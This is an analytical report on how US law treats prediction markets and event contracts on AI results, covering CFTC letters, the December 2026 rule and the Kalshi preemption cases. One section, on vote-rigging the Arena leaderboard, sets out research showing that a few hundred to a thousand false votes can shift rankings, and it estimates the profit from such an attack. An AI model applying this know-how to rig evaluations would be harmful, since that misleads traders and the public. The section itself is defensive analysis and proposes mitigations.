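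This victory was narrow because the court was deciding only whether PredictIt could stay open during the lawsuit. It did not rule that PredictIt had kept to its terms or that its contracts were legal. Judge Ho, who joined the majority, conceded that the majority's theory conflicts with decisions of other appeals courts. Judge Graves dissented because he thought the letter did not settle anyone's rights. Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* suggests that the withdrawal might have survived if the commissioners had issued it themselves and given reasons. The CFTC warned the court that agencies would issue fewer letters if they had to defend each withdrawal in court.

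The dispute ended in PredictIt's favor. In July 2025, the CFTC's staff let the university transfer the market to an American non-profit, the Prediction Market Research Consortium, and accepted several practices the staff had previously objected to. The consortium may hire for-profit companies such as Aristotle for daily operations, pay its academic board, and spend fee income on research. The staff also removed the limit on the number of traders and tied the investment limit to the federal cap on campaign donations, which was then $3,500, roughly four times the old limit and a much bigger increase than inflation.

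PredictIt's operators also later obtained an exchange licence. The market's chief strategy officer was still speaking publicly for it in August 2026 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*).

An AI market could easily repeat PredictIt's trouble over which subjects it covered. The 2014 letter listed a few kinds of question, such as who would win a party's nomination, and PredictIt went beyond them within months. An AI market with permission for benchmark scores could likewise start offering bets on lawsuits, funding rounds and departing executives, because traders ask for them. Its organizer should request a broad category at the start and go back to the staff before offering questions outside it.

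### Polymarket

Polymarket operated without a licence or a no-action letter, and it had no academic purpose. Customers bet on events with USDC, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar. Polymarket used smart contracts, programs that hold and pay out money automatically. Each trade carried a 2% fee, which went to people who supplied money for others to trade against, according to Baker McKenzie's *US CFTC issues $1.4 million fine against crypto betting service Polymarket* (2022).

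In January 2022 the CFTC (2022) announced that it had charged Polymarket and settled the case. The agency treated each market as a pair of binary options and each option as a swap, so Polymarket needed to register as an exchange or a swap execution facility but had done neither. Polymarket had offered more than 900 markets by then, according to the CFTC's order. It paid a fine of $1.4 million, which the agency had reduced because the company cooperated. It had until January 14, less than two weeks, to stop offering the illegal products, according to Katten's *Facilitator of Smart Contracts Protocol Fined $1.4 Million by CFTC*.

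This theory covers more bets than the one the CFTC used against Intrade. The agency no longer had to show that a bet concerned something like gold or unemployment, only that it fit the definition of a swap. Because Polymarket settled, no judge examined whether all 900 markets fit that definition.

Polymarket agreed to keep Americans out, but federal authorities later investigated whether any were still trading there. In November 2024 the FBI searched the home of Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan. The Justice Department and the CFTC closed their investigations in July 2025 without bringing charges. The same month, Polymarket announced that it was buying QCEX, a small exchange that held a CFTC licence.

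InGame reported that by late 2025 Polymarket was filing sports contracts with the CFTC ahead of its US launch. In March 2026, Major League Baseball named it the league's exclusive prediction-market partner (Kalbag, Hinkle and colleagues, 2026, *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*). The authorities now also pursue people who trade on Polymarket, and the law firm Moore & Van Allen (2026) describes an insider-trading case from April 2026.

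The 2022 order is most relevant to crypto-based rating schemes. The CFTC acted against Polymarket even though it ran bets through smart contracts and passed the trading fees to other users. A rating network that lets anyone stake tokens on whether an AI answer is correct would need a different defense, such as arguing that it pays for work.

Polymarket's eventual solution, buying a licensed exchange, is realistic only for a company with its money and customers.

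### What a no-action letter protects against

Under the federal regulations published online in the eCFR, a no-action letter binds only the CFTC division that issued it. The commissioners or any other agency can still sue. An exemptive letter gives more protection because it binds the CFTC itself.

Under a CFTC advisory, third parties may not rely on a no-action letter, so a lab that copied PredictIt's rules exactly would have no protection. The CFTC's definitions of such letters apply only to those issued since January 1999, so the exact force of Iowa's older letters is less clear.

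The letters do not bind states. In 1992 and 2014 the staff wrote that they had no opinion on state law and were not excusing anyone from it, and they told the Iowa professors to check whether universities in other states could take part. An unlicensed market also has a weak claim that federal law displaces state gambling law. The CFTC's exclusive authority over swaps covers those traded on a designated contract market, and a market that operates under a letter isn't one. The economists who proposed a safe harbor for research markets in 2008 wanted Congress to protect these markets from state gambling law, but it never did.

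A no-action letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs either. If a court in Illinois found that a staked-rating scheme was gambling, the letter wouldn't stop raters from suing to recover their losses. Judge Ho's opinion in *Clarke* cites a case in which Trinity Wall Street, a New York church, sued Walmart over a shareholder proposal even though the SEC's staff had sided with the company in a no-action letter. The appeals court treated the letter as the staff's informal view and decided the question for itself, although Walmart won in the end.

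In the 2014 letter, the staff also warned that any changed or omitted fact could void the protection, and they kept the power to withdraw it at their discretion. *Clarke* limits how they can use that power, but only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi have to follow that decision.

### Can a research market on AI get a letter now?

A new research market can ask the CFTC for a no-action letter, but there are few precedents. The CFTC's official history lists only two research markets with such letters, Iowa's and PredictIt's, and the newer dates from 2014. The July 2025 letter changed the terms for an existing market and did not admit a new one.

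CFTC staff still issue letters about event contracts, but mostly to businesses that already have a licence. Kalbag and colleagues describe a series of letters from late 2025 and early 2026 that excuse exchanges and their clearing houses from certain rules on reporting swap data. One exchange told the CFTC that reporting a trade would cost about twenty times what it charged for the trade. The CFTC (2026) gave similar relief to Bitnomial, another licensed exchange. These letters make a licensed market cheaper to run, but they don't let anyone operate without a licence.

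A university that wanted to run a market on AI results would therefore have to base its request to the CFTC on PredictIt's 2025 terms. It would propose a non-profit operator, a board of academics to choose the questions, a limit on each person's investment and a defined range of subjects. The CFTC's rules require the request to describe a proposed activity and all the material facts, so the organizer should ask before opening the market. CFTC staff can refuse the request for any reason.

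PredictIt's letter would not cover a market on AI outputs. It allows contracts on elections, legislation, court decisions, official appointments and similar political events, plus a few economic indicators. Under it, PredictIt could list a bet on whether Congress will pass an AI bill, but not one on which model will lead Arena.

The 2025 terms leave more room for an AI company than the Iowa terms did. A company could perhaps supply the software under contract, as Aristotle does, while academics control the questions and publish the results. The staff might object if the bets were about that company's own models. They would be even less likely to approve staked rating for a company's internal quality checks, because that has no public research purpose.

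### What seems to have attracted enforcement

The fined businesses all took money from the general public, had no investment limit agreed with the CFTC, and opened to Americans without its permission. The academic markets asked the CFTC for permission first, accepted limits and promised not to make a profit. It is impossible to tell how much each of these features mattered, because there are so few cases and the features nearly always appear together.

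PredictIt became more commercial over time. By 2022 a for-profit company was running it, and it charged substantial fees on unapproved contracts. CFTC staff responded by trying to close it, but the agency never fined it. This suggests that prior permission and small stakes may protect an operator from penalties even after the academic purpose has faded. The CFTC may also have held back because the operator was a foreign university, or because the court had intervened.

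Popularity alone doesn't explain the difference. By the time the Fifth Circuit ruled, traders had exchanged 47.5 million shares in PredictIt's market on the 2024 Republican presidential nominee, though each share was worth at most a dollar.

The CFTC did not charge customers for placing bets in either of the cases that ended in fines, even though the exchange requirement applies to customers too. Raters in an unlicensed scheme therefore probably face less risk from the CFTC than the scheme's sponsor does.

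How regulators treat an unlicensed market may depend as much on when it operates as on how it is designed. The CFTC fined Polymarket and tried to close PredictIt in 2022, but by the end of 2025 both had its permission to operate. In between, Kalshi won a court case over election contracts, and a new administration took a friendlier view of the industry. Most of this goodwill has gone to licensed markets, and it may not last. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so an AI market that opens without permission in 2026 could still face a fine in 2031 for its first bets.

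## Which contracts on AI results may a licensed exchange list?

A CFTC-licensed exchange can list a contract on an AI result without the agency's prior approval. Under self-certification, the exchange sends the CFTC the contract's terms and certifies that they comply with the Commodity Exchange Act and the agency's rules. Trading can start on the next business day. So if Kalshi lists a contract, Kalshi considers it lawful and the CFTC has not intervened, but the agency has not necessarily approved it.

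An exchange that wants a firmer answer can ask the CFTC for approval, a step the Congressional Research Service describes as a voluntary alternative. CFTC staff may also comment on a draft, though the CFTC calls such guidance preliminary and non-binding. Waiting for either makes little sense for a contract on which model will lead a ranking next Friday. These contracts come in long series that differ only in their dates, and KPMG (2026) reports that the CFTC has explained when an exchange may certify closely related event contracts as a class.

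Two rules do the most to limit which contracts an exchange can certify. The Special Rule lets the CFTC block contracts on a few sensitive subjects, including gaming. The other rule requires that contracts on any subject not be readily susceptible to manipulation. The Special Rule should pose little problem for most contracts on AI results. The manipulation rule is a bigger problem for contracts on rankings that anyone can vote in.

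### What does it mean for a contract to "involve" gaming?

In 2010 Congress let the CFTC block contracts in excluded commodities if they "involve" unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or a similar activity that the agency adds by rule. To block a contract, the CFTC must also find it contrary to the public interest. Congress didn't define "involve", "gaming" or "public interest", and most of the disputes have been over the first two.

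Under one reading, staking money on an uncertain event is gaming, so a contract that lets traders do this involves gaming. Under the other, a contract involves gaming only if the event is part of a game. The first reading would let the CFTC review almost any event contract, including every contract on AI.

The CFTC avoided the question in its 2011 regulation, which, as Cahill points out, banned all five named categories without defining them or requiring any analysis of the public interest. The next year, the agency used the first reading to stop Nadex from listing contracts on US elections. It reasoned that several states treat betting on elections as gambling, that the contracts had little use for hedging, and that they might harm the elections.

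In 2023 the CFTC issued a similar order against Kalshi's contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 federal judge Jia Cobb in Washington ruled in its favor. She held that the Special Rule is about the underlying event, and that an election is neither a game nor unlawful. The CFTC appealed but dropped the appeal in 2025.

While that lawsuit was pending, the agency also tried to write the first reading into its regulations. The CFTC's *Event Contracts* (2024) proposed a definition of gaming that included staking something of value on "a contest of others", which could easily have covered a bet on which model will lead Arena. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in February 2026, and its new chairman, Michael Selig, called it a "frolic into merit regulation", according to Markets Media's *CFTC Withdraws Event Contracts Rule Proposal* (2026).

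In June 2026 the CFTC proposed a replacement that adopts the second reading. The agency mainly argues that terrorism, assassination and war are all things that happen in the world, so "gaming" should be too. If gaming meant risking money for a prize, the category would cover every event contract, because every one involves that.

### The December 2026 rule

The CFTC approved the final rule, release 9334-26, on December 4, 2026. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, reports that it takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, which means February 2027 at the earliest. Until then the 2011 ban formally remains in effect, though exchanges have listed many sports contracts despite it.

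Under the final rule, as in the June proposal, a contract "involves" an activity only if something that happens in the activity determines how the contract settles. The CFTC gave several examples in June. A contract on how many touchdowns a player scores involves gaming, but one on attendance at the same game doesn't, because ticket buyers determine attendance. A contract on whether someone will commit a murder involves unlawful activity, but one on whether a court will convict a person of fraud doesn't, because a conviction is a lawful act.

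The same distinction applies to contracts on AI misuse. The CFTC would very likely block a contract on whether criminals will use an AI model to break into a bank by March, because it concerns unlawful activity. But an exchange could list a contract on whether prosecutors will win a conviction for the break-in without coming under the Special Rule.

A contract that does involve a listed activity isn't automatically banned, which is the biggest change from 2011. The CFTC has to weigh the public interest. The June proposal has three general factors:

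- whether the contract helps people hedge, produces useful information or promotes responsible innovation
- whether it carries a particular risk of manipulation, unclear settlement or misuse of confidential information
- whether the exchange can supervise it properly

No single factor is decisive. An exchange doesn't have to show that anyone would hedge with the contract, although a real hedging use would count strongly in its favor. The CFTC would also consider whether a ban would push traders to foreign markets with less supervision, which favors listing almost any popular contract.

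Under the proposed timetable, the CFTC has 10 days after a contract is listed to open a review, and then 90 days to decide. Staff must explain their concerns by day 15, and the exchange can reply by day 30. Staff can make a recommendation by day 60, which the exchange can answer by day 70. If the CFTC hasn't issued an order by the deadline, the contract can stay listed.

During a review the CFTC may ask the exchange to suspend trading, but the June text doesn't give it the power to require a suspension. A contract on which model is top at the end of the week would therefore usually settle long before the CFTC finished its review. The review would matter more for later contracts in the series, especially as the CFTC could combine similar contracts from several exchanges into one review.

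### Are contests between AI models games?

The CFTC's June proposal defines gaming as an activity that has rules, that participants typically engage in for recreation or to entertain others, and that produces measurable results which depend on their luck, skill or athletic ability while they take part. If the final rule keeps this definition, most contracts on AI results will fall outside it. A release date, for example, is a business decision and not part of any game.

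A ranking such as Arena has rules and produces a measurable result, but it seems to fail the first condition because companies enter their models mainly to attract customers. Some people probably vote for fun, though voters are closer to judges than to players.

The CFTC also separates games from contests, in which participants compete for an honor or position on their general merits. Its examples of contests include elections, the Nobel Prize and baseball's Cy Young Award, for which writers vote on the best pitchers. It counts a figure skating competition as a game, but not an award for "figure skater of the year." Leading Arena after thousands of votes looks more like winning that award than winning a skating competition.

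The comparison isn't perfect. An Arena voter judges two answers on a screen, much as a skating judge marks one routine, and doesn't consider the model's general reputation. The CFTC also looks at whether the judges assess only skill shown during the activity, not at whether they are people or algorithms. An exchange would therefore do better to rely on the ranking's purpose than on the fact that people vote.

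**Mathematics contests** are harder to classify. The CFTC interprets "recreation" to include the satisfaction of meeting a challenge and the enjoyment of competing, and many teenagers enter a mathematics olympiad for those reasons. Suppose a contract pays if an AI model earns a gold-medal score on the olympiad's problems. The company that enters the model wants publicity, but the CFTC looks at why participants *typically* take part, and it expects an activity to remain a game even when one participant has a different purpose.

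Whether an exchange may list a contract on a model's olympiad result may depend on where the model does the problems. If the organizers admit it to the olympiad and mark its paper alongside the students', the contract probably involves gaming. If the company runs the same problems in its own office a week later, the event is more like a product test. A contract on a benchmark that people don't take for recreation should be the least likely to count as gaming.

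If a mathematics contest counts as a game, the CFTC is also likely to object to a contract that settles solely on it when the participants are below college level. An exchange could argue that a contract on an AI model's score isn't a bet on children, but this argument would work only if the CFTC treated the model as a separate participant.

**Chess and video games** almost certainly count. The CFTC names chess as an example of a game of skill and includes e-sports in its definition. People typically play chess for recreation, even though a chess program doesn't, and a company that broadcasts a tournament between models is trying to entertain an audience. An exchange could try to argue that a video game becomes a benchmark when researchers use it to test a model in private.

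The CFTC would then apply extra factors that it designed for sports. A contract on who wins the match is more likely to be allowed than one on a single move, because the CFTC dislikes contracts that settle on one discrete action. It reasons that many participants contribute to a final score over a long period, and nobody can fix the result alone without leaving a suspicious pattern. This reasoning is weaker for AI models, because a developer could make its model lose by changing one setting, and there would be no teammates to notice. AI tournaments also generally lack the independent governing bodies and disciplinary procedures that count in a sport's favor.

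### What exchanges have actually listed

Contracts on the "best" model mostly settle on Arena's ranking, but they don't all use the same part of it. Kalshi uses a column called Rank (UB), which accounts for uncertainty in the scores. A model's rank in that column is one plus the number of models that are better by a statistically clear margin, so several models can share first place. Kalshi breaks ties by score, then number of votes, then release date.

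Other listings use different columns. Accrue's *Top AI model on April 24* describes a market, worded like Polymarket's, that uses the raw score with "style control" on, which adjusts for the effect of length and formatting on votes. Struct's *Will any other model be the top AI model on April 24*, a page for one outcome of that market, shows 35 traders. Two weeks later, a similar market used the rank with style control off. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31* covers five thresholds for the highest score of 2026.

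| Question | What settles it | First tiebreaker | Trading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked model on a set date | Rank (UB) at 10 a.m. Eastern | Higher Arena score | Varies by date | Kalshi |
| Top model on April 24, 2026 | Score at noon Eastern, style control on | Alphabetical order | $1,182 on one outcome | Accrue; Struct |
| Best model on May 8, 2026 | Rank at noon Eastern, style control off | Higher Arena score | About $2,000 on one outcome | Struct |
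| Highest score by December 31, 2026 | Any score reached, style control off | None needed | $95,000 over five thresholds | Accrue |

Markets on AI results are small compared with total trading on licensed prediction markets, which the CFTC puts at over $25 billion for 2025. Monthly questions about the leading company attract more money than weekly ones about single models. Orrery's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score* lists $145,800 of trading on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of April 2026. Questions about release dates can attract far more. Bets on the release date of one OpenAI model totaled nearly $10 million.

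Some of the terms could surprise traders. In the May market, any model not on the original list counted as "Other", including any released after trading opened. In the market on the year's highest score, every unmet threshold resolves to "No" if Arena disappears permanently, so traders who bet against high scores would profit from its closure. Older Kalshi terms link to a copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and let Kalshi start a review of the outcome at its sole discretion. The 2026 listings use Arena's own site.

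A dispute over the 2026 Super Bowl shows how much such discretion can matter. Traders had bet $47.3 million on Kalshi's market about who would perform at halftime. The rapper Cardi B danced on stage, but it was unclear whether she sang. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi decided it couldn't tell if this was a "performance". Kalshi settled the market at the last price before trading paused, paying 26 cents for each "Yes" contract and 74 cents for each "No".

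One trader who had bet on "Yes" complained to the CFTC and asked for about $3,700. According to the law firm Steptoe, the agency responded that prediction markets run under their own rulebooks, which it doesn't write. The CFTC probably wouldn't settle a similar complaint about a contract on AI results either.

"Release" could easily prove as ambiguous in AI contracts as "performance" did. A company might give a new model to 500 testers, offer it only to business customers, or add it to an app under an old name. A good contract would specify which of these count as a release before anyone trades.

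### How cheaply can someone move an AI ranking?

Arena's scores work much like chess ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A model with a 5-point lead should win only about 50.7% of comparisons with its rival. A contract on which model ranks first can pay a dollar or nothing depending on that small difference.

A small number of false votes might be enough. Suppose a model has won half of its 10,000 honest votes against equally good opponents. Another 150 false votes in its favor would raise its win rate to about 50.7% and its score by about 5 points.

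The attacker first has to identify which model wrote each answer, because Arena hides the names until after the vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could do this more than 95% of the time. In an offline simulation of Arena, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. The researchers worked with Arena's developers on defenses, including logins and tests to keep out bots, that should make such an attack much more expensive.

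Waiting for the target model to appear is slow. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, estimated that each of the more than 190 models then on Arena would appear in only about 1% of new comparisons. At that rate, the 150 false votes in the example would take about 15,000 comparisons. But the scores are all connected, so a vote between two other models can help the target, for instance by lowering a rival's score. Using about 1.7 million past votes, the team found that an attacker who also rigged such votes could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of new votes.

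The top of the ranking can be fragile even without an attack. Another 2025 paper, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first in one set of Arena data. The researchers chose those two votes for their effect, so removing two others might not change the leader. Still, a contract can settle on a lead that is almost meaningless.

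Developers can also influence the ranking without casting any votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and chance typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest scorer would have appeared about 20 points better than it was. New votes after the release should gradually remove this advantage, but a contract might settle first.

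The same team submitted two identical copies of one model and got scores 17 points apart. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete with Meta's. Versions of a model can also differ in ways that matter to voters. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, first reached second place on Arena, but Meta's public release later ranked 32nd.

### Would an attack pay?

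On the Orrery page, the contract on Anthropic having the best model at the end of April stood at 91 cents. Someone who bought 10,000 "No" contracts at 9 cents each would spend $900 and receive $10,000 if another company came first. If putting another company first took a thousand false votes, the attacker would earn about $9 for each vote, which takes only a few clicks.

An attack would be harder in practice. A price of 91 cents suggests that Anthropic had a comfortable lead, so an attacker would need more votes than in a close race. There might not be enough sellers at 9 cents, and a sudden large order would attract attention. The April 24 market was too small to be worth attacking, since traders had put only $1,182 into the outcome that Struct lists. Both vote-rigging studies also date from early 2025, before Arena had all its current defenses.

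An exchange may list a contract that could be manipulated, as long as it can't be manipulated "readily", and the exchange makes the first judgment on that when it certifies the contract. Kalshi can point to Arena's defenses, its own surveillance and the modest sums at stake. A critic can reply that a few hundred votes from anonymous users are easier to arrange than a fixed football match. The critic's case is strongest for contracts on a close race at a fixed hour. It is much weaker for contracts on release dates, though those raise a separate problem of insider trading.

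The CFTC has let exchanges list contracts on AI rankings for about two years, which suggests that it isn't very worried about them, though it may never have looked closely at such small markets. If the markets grow, the same contract terms could become harder to defend, because manipulating a ranking would earn more without costing more.

### Settlement terms that would reduce the risk

Many event contracts settle on a snapshot. Averaging the ranking over a week or two instead gives only limited protection against false votes, because Arena's scores are cumulative and a false vote cast before the averaging period still counts throughout it. The main benefit is that Arena has more time to notice such votes.

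An exchange could get more of that benefit by settling the contract later. A contract on which model led on April 30 could settle in mid-May, using a ranking for that date that Arena has corrected by removing suspicious votes. Traders would have to leave their money in the market for another two weeks. The exchange would also need Arena's agreement to publish the corrected ranking.

A contract could also pay less for a narrow lead. Under Kalshi's Rank (UB), top models that are too close to separate already tie, but the tiebreaker then picks one winner on the raw score. If the contract instead paid 50 cents on each of two tied models, an attacker who turned a tie into a narrow lead would gain nothing. Pushing a model from second place into a tie would still pay, but only half as much. The Super Bowl dispute suggests that traders resent a split they didn't expect, so the exchange would have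 to display the rule prominently from the start.

A contract could also pay according to the score itself, such as one cent for every point above 1,500, up to a dollar. Raising the score by 5 points would then add 5 cents to each contract, or $500 on 10,000 contracts. If those 10,000 contracts each paid a dollar for first place instead, the same 5 points could decide the whole $10,000. The disadvantage is that most people are more interested in who will be first.

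Limiting the size of bets reduces what a trader can gain by manipulating a ranking. Kalshi sets a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per member for each model. Traders may exceed this level, but once they reach it, the exchange can ask them to explain the position and stop them from adding to it. A lower level would suit a ranking that a thousand votes might change, but it would work only if the exchange could also detect one person trading through several accounts.

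Arena could help more than any contract term. If Arena and the exchange shared their records of votes and bets, they could check whether people who bet on a model also voted for it in unusual numbers. The CFTC proposed to count such arrangements with sports leagues in an exchange's favor when it reviews sports contracts. An exchange is free to make a similar arrangement with Arena, even though the Special Rule probably doesn't apply to rankings.

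The contract could deal with selective submissions by counting only versions that the public can use, under the name on the developer's website. It could also require a minimum number of votes since release. A benchmark with secret questions and an independent examiner would avoid the voting problem, but traders could profit from leaked questions.

### New limits on advertising and funding

On December 3, 2026, the day before it approved the final rule, the CFTC proposed separate rules on how prediction markets deal with the general public. Gayed reports that the proposal, which isn't binding yet, would restrict advertising, influencer promotions that don't disclose payment, "risk-free" trading bonuses, bookmaker-style odds and funding by credit card.

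The proposal would change how an exchange sells AI contracts more than which ones it can list. An exchange that paid a popular AI commentator to discuss its odds on the next top model would have to make sure the audience knew about the payment. It might also have to stop offering new customers a "risk-free" first bet on their favorite chatbot. Losing such promotions could hurt small markets most, because a weekly AI contract with 35 traders needs new customers before its price is very informative.

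## Can a state forbid what the federal regulator allows?

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a state can enforce its gambling laws against a CFTC-licensed exchange. Four ruled in 2026, one for Kalshi and three for the states. All four cases were about sports, so no court considered a contract on an AI result.

The dispute is about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Express preemption applies when Congress writes in a statute that state law must give way. Field preemption applies when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

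The Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on a designated contract market (DCM). Kalshi argues that states therefore have no power over the contracts it lists. The CFTC agrees, and in February 2026 it told a court that states shouldn't "invade" its jurisdiction by "re-characterizing swaps trading on DCMs as illegal gambling", according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Sued by Nevada After Ninth Circuit Clears the Way*. The states reply that they have always policed gambling, and that betting on a game is still gambling even if an exchange calls the bet a swap.

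A court has to decide whether the contract is a swap and, if it is, whether the Act displaces state gambling law. Kalshi has to win on both points.

### The four appellate rulings

All four cases were at an early stage. The courts had to decide whether to block the state from acting while Kalshi's lawsuit continued, a decision that depends mainly on how likely Kalshi is to win.

| Court and date (2026) | State | Result | Are sports contracts swaps? | Does federal law protect exchange-traded swaps from state gambling law? |
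|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit, April 6 | New Jersey | 2–1 for Kalshi | Yes | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit, August 28 | Nevada | 3–0 for the state | Probably not | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit, September | Ohio and Tennessee | 3–0 for the states | No | Apparently not |
| Fourth Circuit, November 17 | Maryland | 2–1 for the state | No shared reasoning | No shared reasoning |

**New Jersey** ordered Kalshi to stop offering sports contracts, partly because the state's constitution restricts betting on college sports. A district judge blocked the state from enforcing its laws, and the Third Circuit upheld that decision in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* (2026). Kalshi had to show only a "reasonable chance" of winning, which in that court can be less than 50%.

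The majority read the definition of a swap literally. A game's result can affect sponsors, advertisers, television networks and local communities, so it is "associated with" a potential economic consequence. The majority found both field and conflict preemption. It defined the field as trading on licensed exchanges, where the CFTC is in charge, rather than gambling, which states have traditionally regulated. It also held that a New Jersey ban would bring back the patchwork of state rules that Congress had created the CFTC to replace.

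Judge Roth dissented. Roth thought the contracts fit the plain words of the definition of a swap but didn't decide the question, because state law would apply either way. In Roth's view, courts should presume that Congress leaves traditional state powers alone unless it clearly says otherwise. The Act also preserves some state authority, which suggests that Congress never meant to replace all state law in this area. Roth also saw no conflict between state and federal law, because the CFTC's 2011 regulation banned gaming contracts too.

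Nevada won in the Ninth Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026). A district judge had blocked the state from acting against Kalshi, then lifted the block. The appeals court upheld that decision for sports contracts because they are sports bets and probably not swaps.

The judges gave several reasons for this reading. People don't ordinarily call a team's victory an "event". An event must also be *inherently* associated with an economic consequence, so indirect effects don't count. If sports bets were swaps, every bet at an ordinary sportsbook would be illegal, as Kalshi's opponents had warned. The judges also doubted that Congress had used general words in a Wall Street reform law to give the CFTC control of an industry in which Americans bet almost $150 billion in 2024.

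The court also used against Kalshi the company's own argument from its 2024 case over election contracts, that "Congress did not want sports betting to be conducted on derivatives markets".

The court also relied on the 2011 regulation, which it held made it unlawful for Kalshi to list the contracts at all. This reason may not last, because the CFTC's December rule will replace the ban. Writing separately, Judge Lee noted that the Special Rule says the CFTC "may" block gaming contracts, which implies that some of them could be lawful swaps, but saw no need to resolve this while the 2011 ban was in force. The court's reading of "swap" doesn't depend on the ban. On the same day, the Ninth Circuit (2026) applied that reading to sports contracts offered through Robinhood.

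Before the cases reached the Sixth Circuit, a judge in Tennessee had blocked the state from acting against Kalshi, while a judge in Ohio had refused to block Ohio from doing so. Tupikova (2026), in *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*, reports that the court held that the contracts aren't swaps and that federal commodities law wouldn't shield them from state gambling law.

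Kalshi has asked the full Sixth Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the CFTC's October proposals "substantially undermine" the ruling, according to Law360's *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling*. That argument is fairly weak while the proposals aren't final. A final rule might carry more weight, because Congress expressly told the CFTC and the SEC to "further define" swaps.

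Maryland won the most recent ruling. The Fourth Circuit voted 2–1 (Raymond, 2026, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*) to uphold a district judge's refusal to grant Kalshi an injunction against the state. The district judge had pointed out that the Special Rule lets the CFTC block contracts involving activity that is unlawful under state law, so Congress must have expected some state laws to keep operating. The two appeals judges in the majority had different reasons (Tupikova, 2026, *Fourth Circuit Refuses Kalshi Injunction Against Maryland*). Kalshi said their disagreement "demonstrates there is no unified coherent legal argument against prediction markets". The ruling lets Maryland enforce its law, but it is a poor guide to how the court would treat contracts on other subjects.

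### Why it matters how the states won

The Ninth and Sixth Circuits both ruled against Kalshi, but an exchange that lists AI contracts would much prefer the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. Giovanetto notes in *Where The 3 Prediction Market Appellate Rulings Diverge* that the courts disagree about the scope of preemption as well as what counts as a swap.

Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, a state can't regulate a real swap on a licensed exchange, so an exchange that persuades the court that its AI contract is a swap has a complete defense to state gambling law. If the Sixth Circuit's second holding extends to real swaps, state gambling law could still apply to the exchange even after it proved that its contract is a swap.

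Ohio's lawyer, Mathura Sridharan, argued for the second position at the Sixth Circuit. According to InGame, she said that "exclusive jurisdiction" only divides work among federal agencies and is "a really weird way to say preemption", because Congress used the words "supersedes and preempts" elsewhere in the Act.

The Ninth Circuit gave two answers to this kind of argument. First, "exclusive" ordinarily means that everyone else is excluded, including states. Second, the Act preserves state regulators' powers "except as hereinabove provided", and that exception would have no effect if the grant of exclusive jurisdiction took nothing away from them. The second answer is stronger because it gives effect to every word. Roth's presumption against preemption is the best reply, though federal judges disagree about whether it applies when a statute has an express preemption clause.

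### Lawsuits, criminal charges and the Supreme Court

The CFTC has also taken states to court. In late October 2026, it sued Utah to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies (Vladeck, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, 2026). The Defiant's *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (2026) includes reports that the CFTC's chairman called the prosecution "blatant overreach" and that the agency has sued Louisiana over a prediction-market shutdown.

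An exchange can therefore face opposite demands. A state may order it to turn away the state's residents, which the exchange can do by checking customers' locations, while the CFTC pushes exchanges to ease geographic restrictions. Kalshi argued that excluding Nevadans would break a federal rule requiring "impartial access" to its markets. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, and thought blocking customers in one state was unlikely to be too costly for a company of Kalshi's size. A small exchange with only AI contracts might find the cost harder to bear.

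The Supreme Court could settle the dispute for the whole country. By early September, New Jersey had asked it to do so (Allyn, 2026, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*). Three petitions from the Third and Ninth Circuit cases were pending on November 9. After the Maryland ruling on November 17, Reuters described Supreme Court review as only a possibility.

The justices could reject all three petitions, but disagreement among appeals courts is one of the main reasons they take cases. Vladeck thinks they will have to step in, perhaps this term. If they accept a case after the January cut-off for arguments this term, a decision could take until 2028.

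Garman warns in *The Preemption Gap In Prediction Market High Court Petitions* that one of the three petitions wouldn't let the Court reach express preemption, so choosing it would leave part of the dispute unresolved. That petition may be New Jersey's, because the Third Circuit relied on field and conflict preemption.

### How far do the rulings reach beyond sports?

The Third Circuit's reasoning easily covers AI contracts. If a basketball game has enough economic consequences because advertisers care about it, so does the release of a commercial product. A contract on a release date or a ranking would be a swap, and states couldn't use gambling law against a licensed exchange that listed it. But the majority accepted that the Act preserves state claims for fraud and negligence, so traders could sue an exchange that lied to them about how it would settle an AI contract.

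The Ninth Circuit's test requires a closer comparison between AI results and games. Most of a game's economic value comes from its taking place, because the stadium has already sold the tickets and the network has already sold the advertising, whichever team wins. Judge Lee thought it "somewhat fanciful" to associate one game in a 162-game season with a financial consequence.

A contract on a model's release date could offset a risk that already exists, because a delay can cost the developer and its customers money whether or not anyone bets. If a new model would bring in $100 million a month, a two-month delay would cost or postpone about $200 million in sales. The court objected that sports contracts, by contrast, create risk "where none previously existed".

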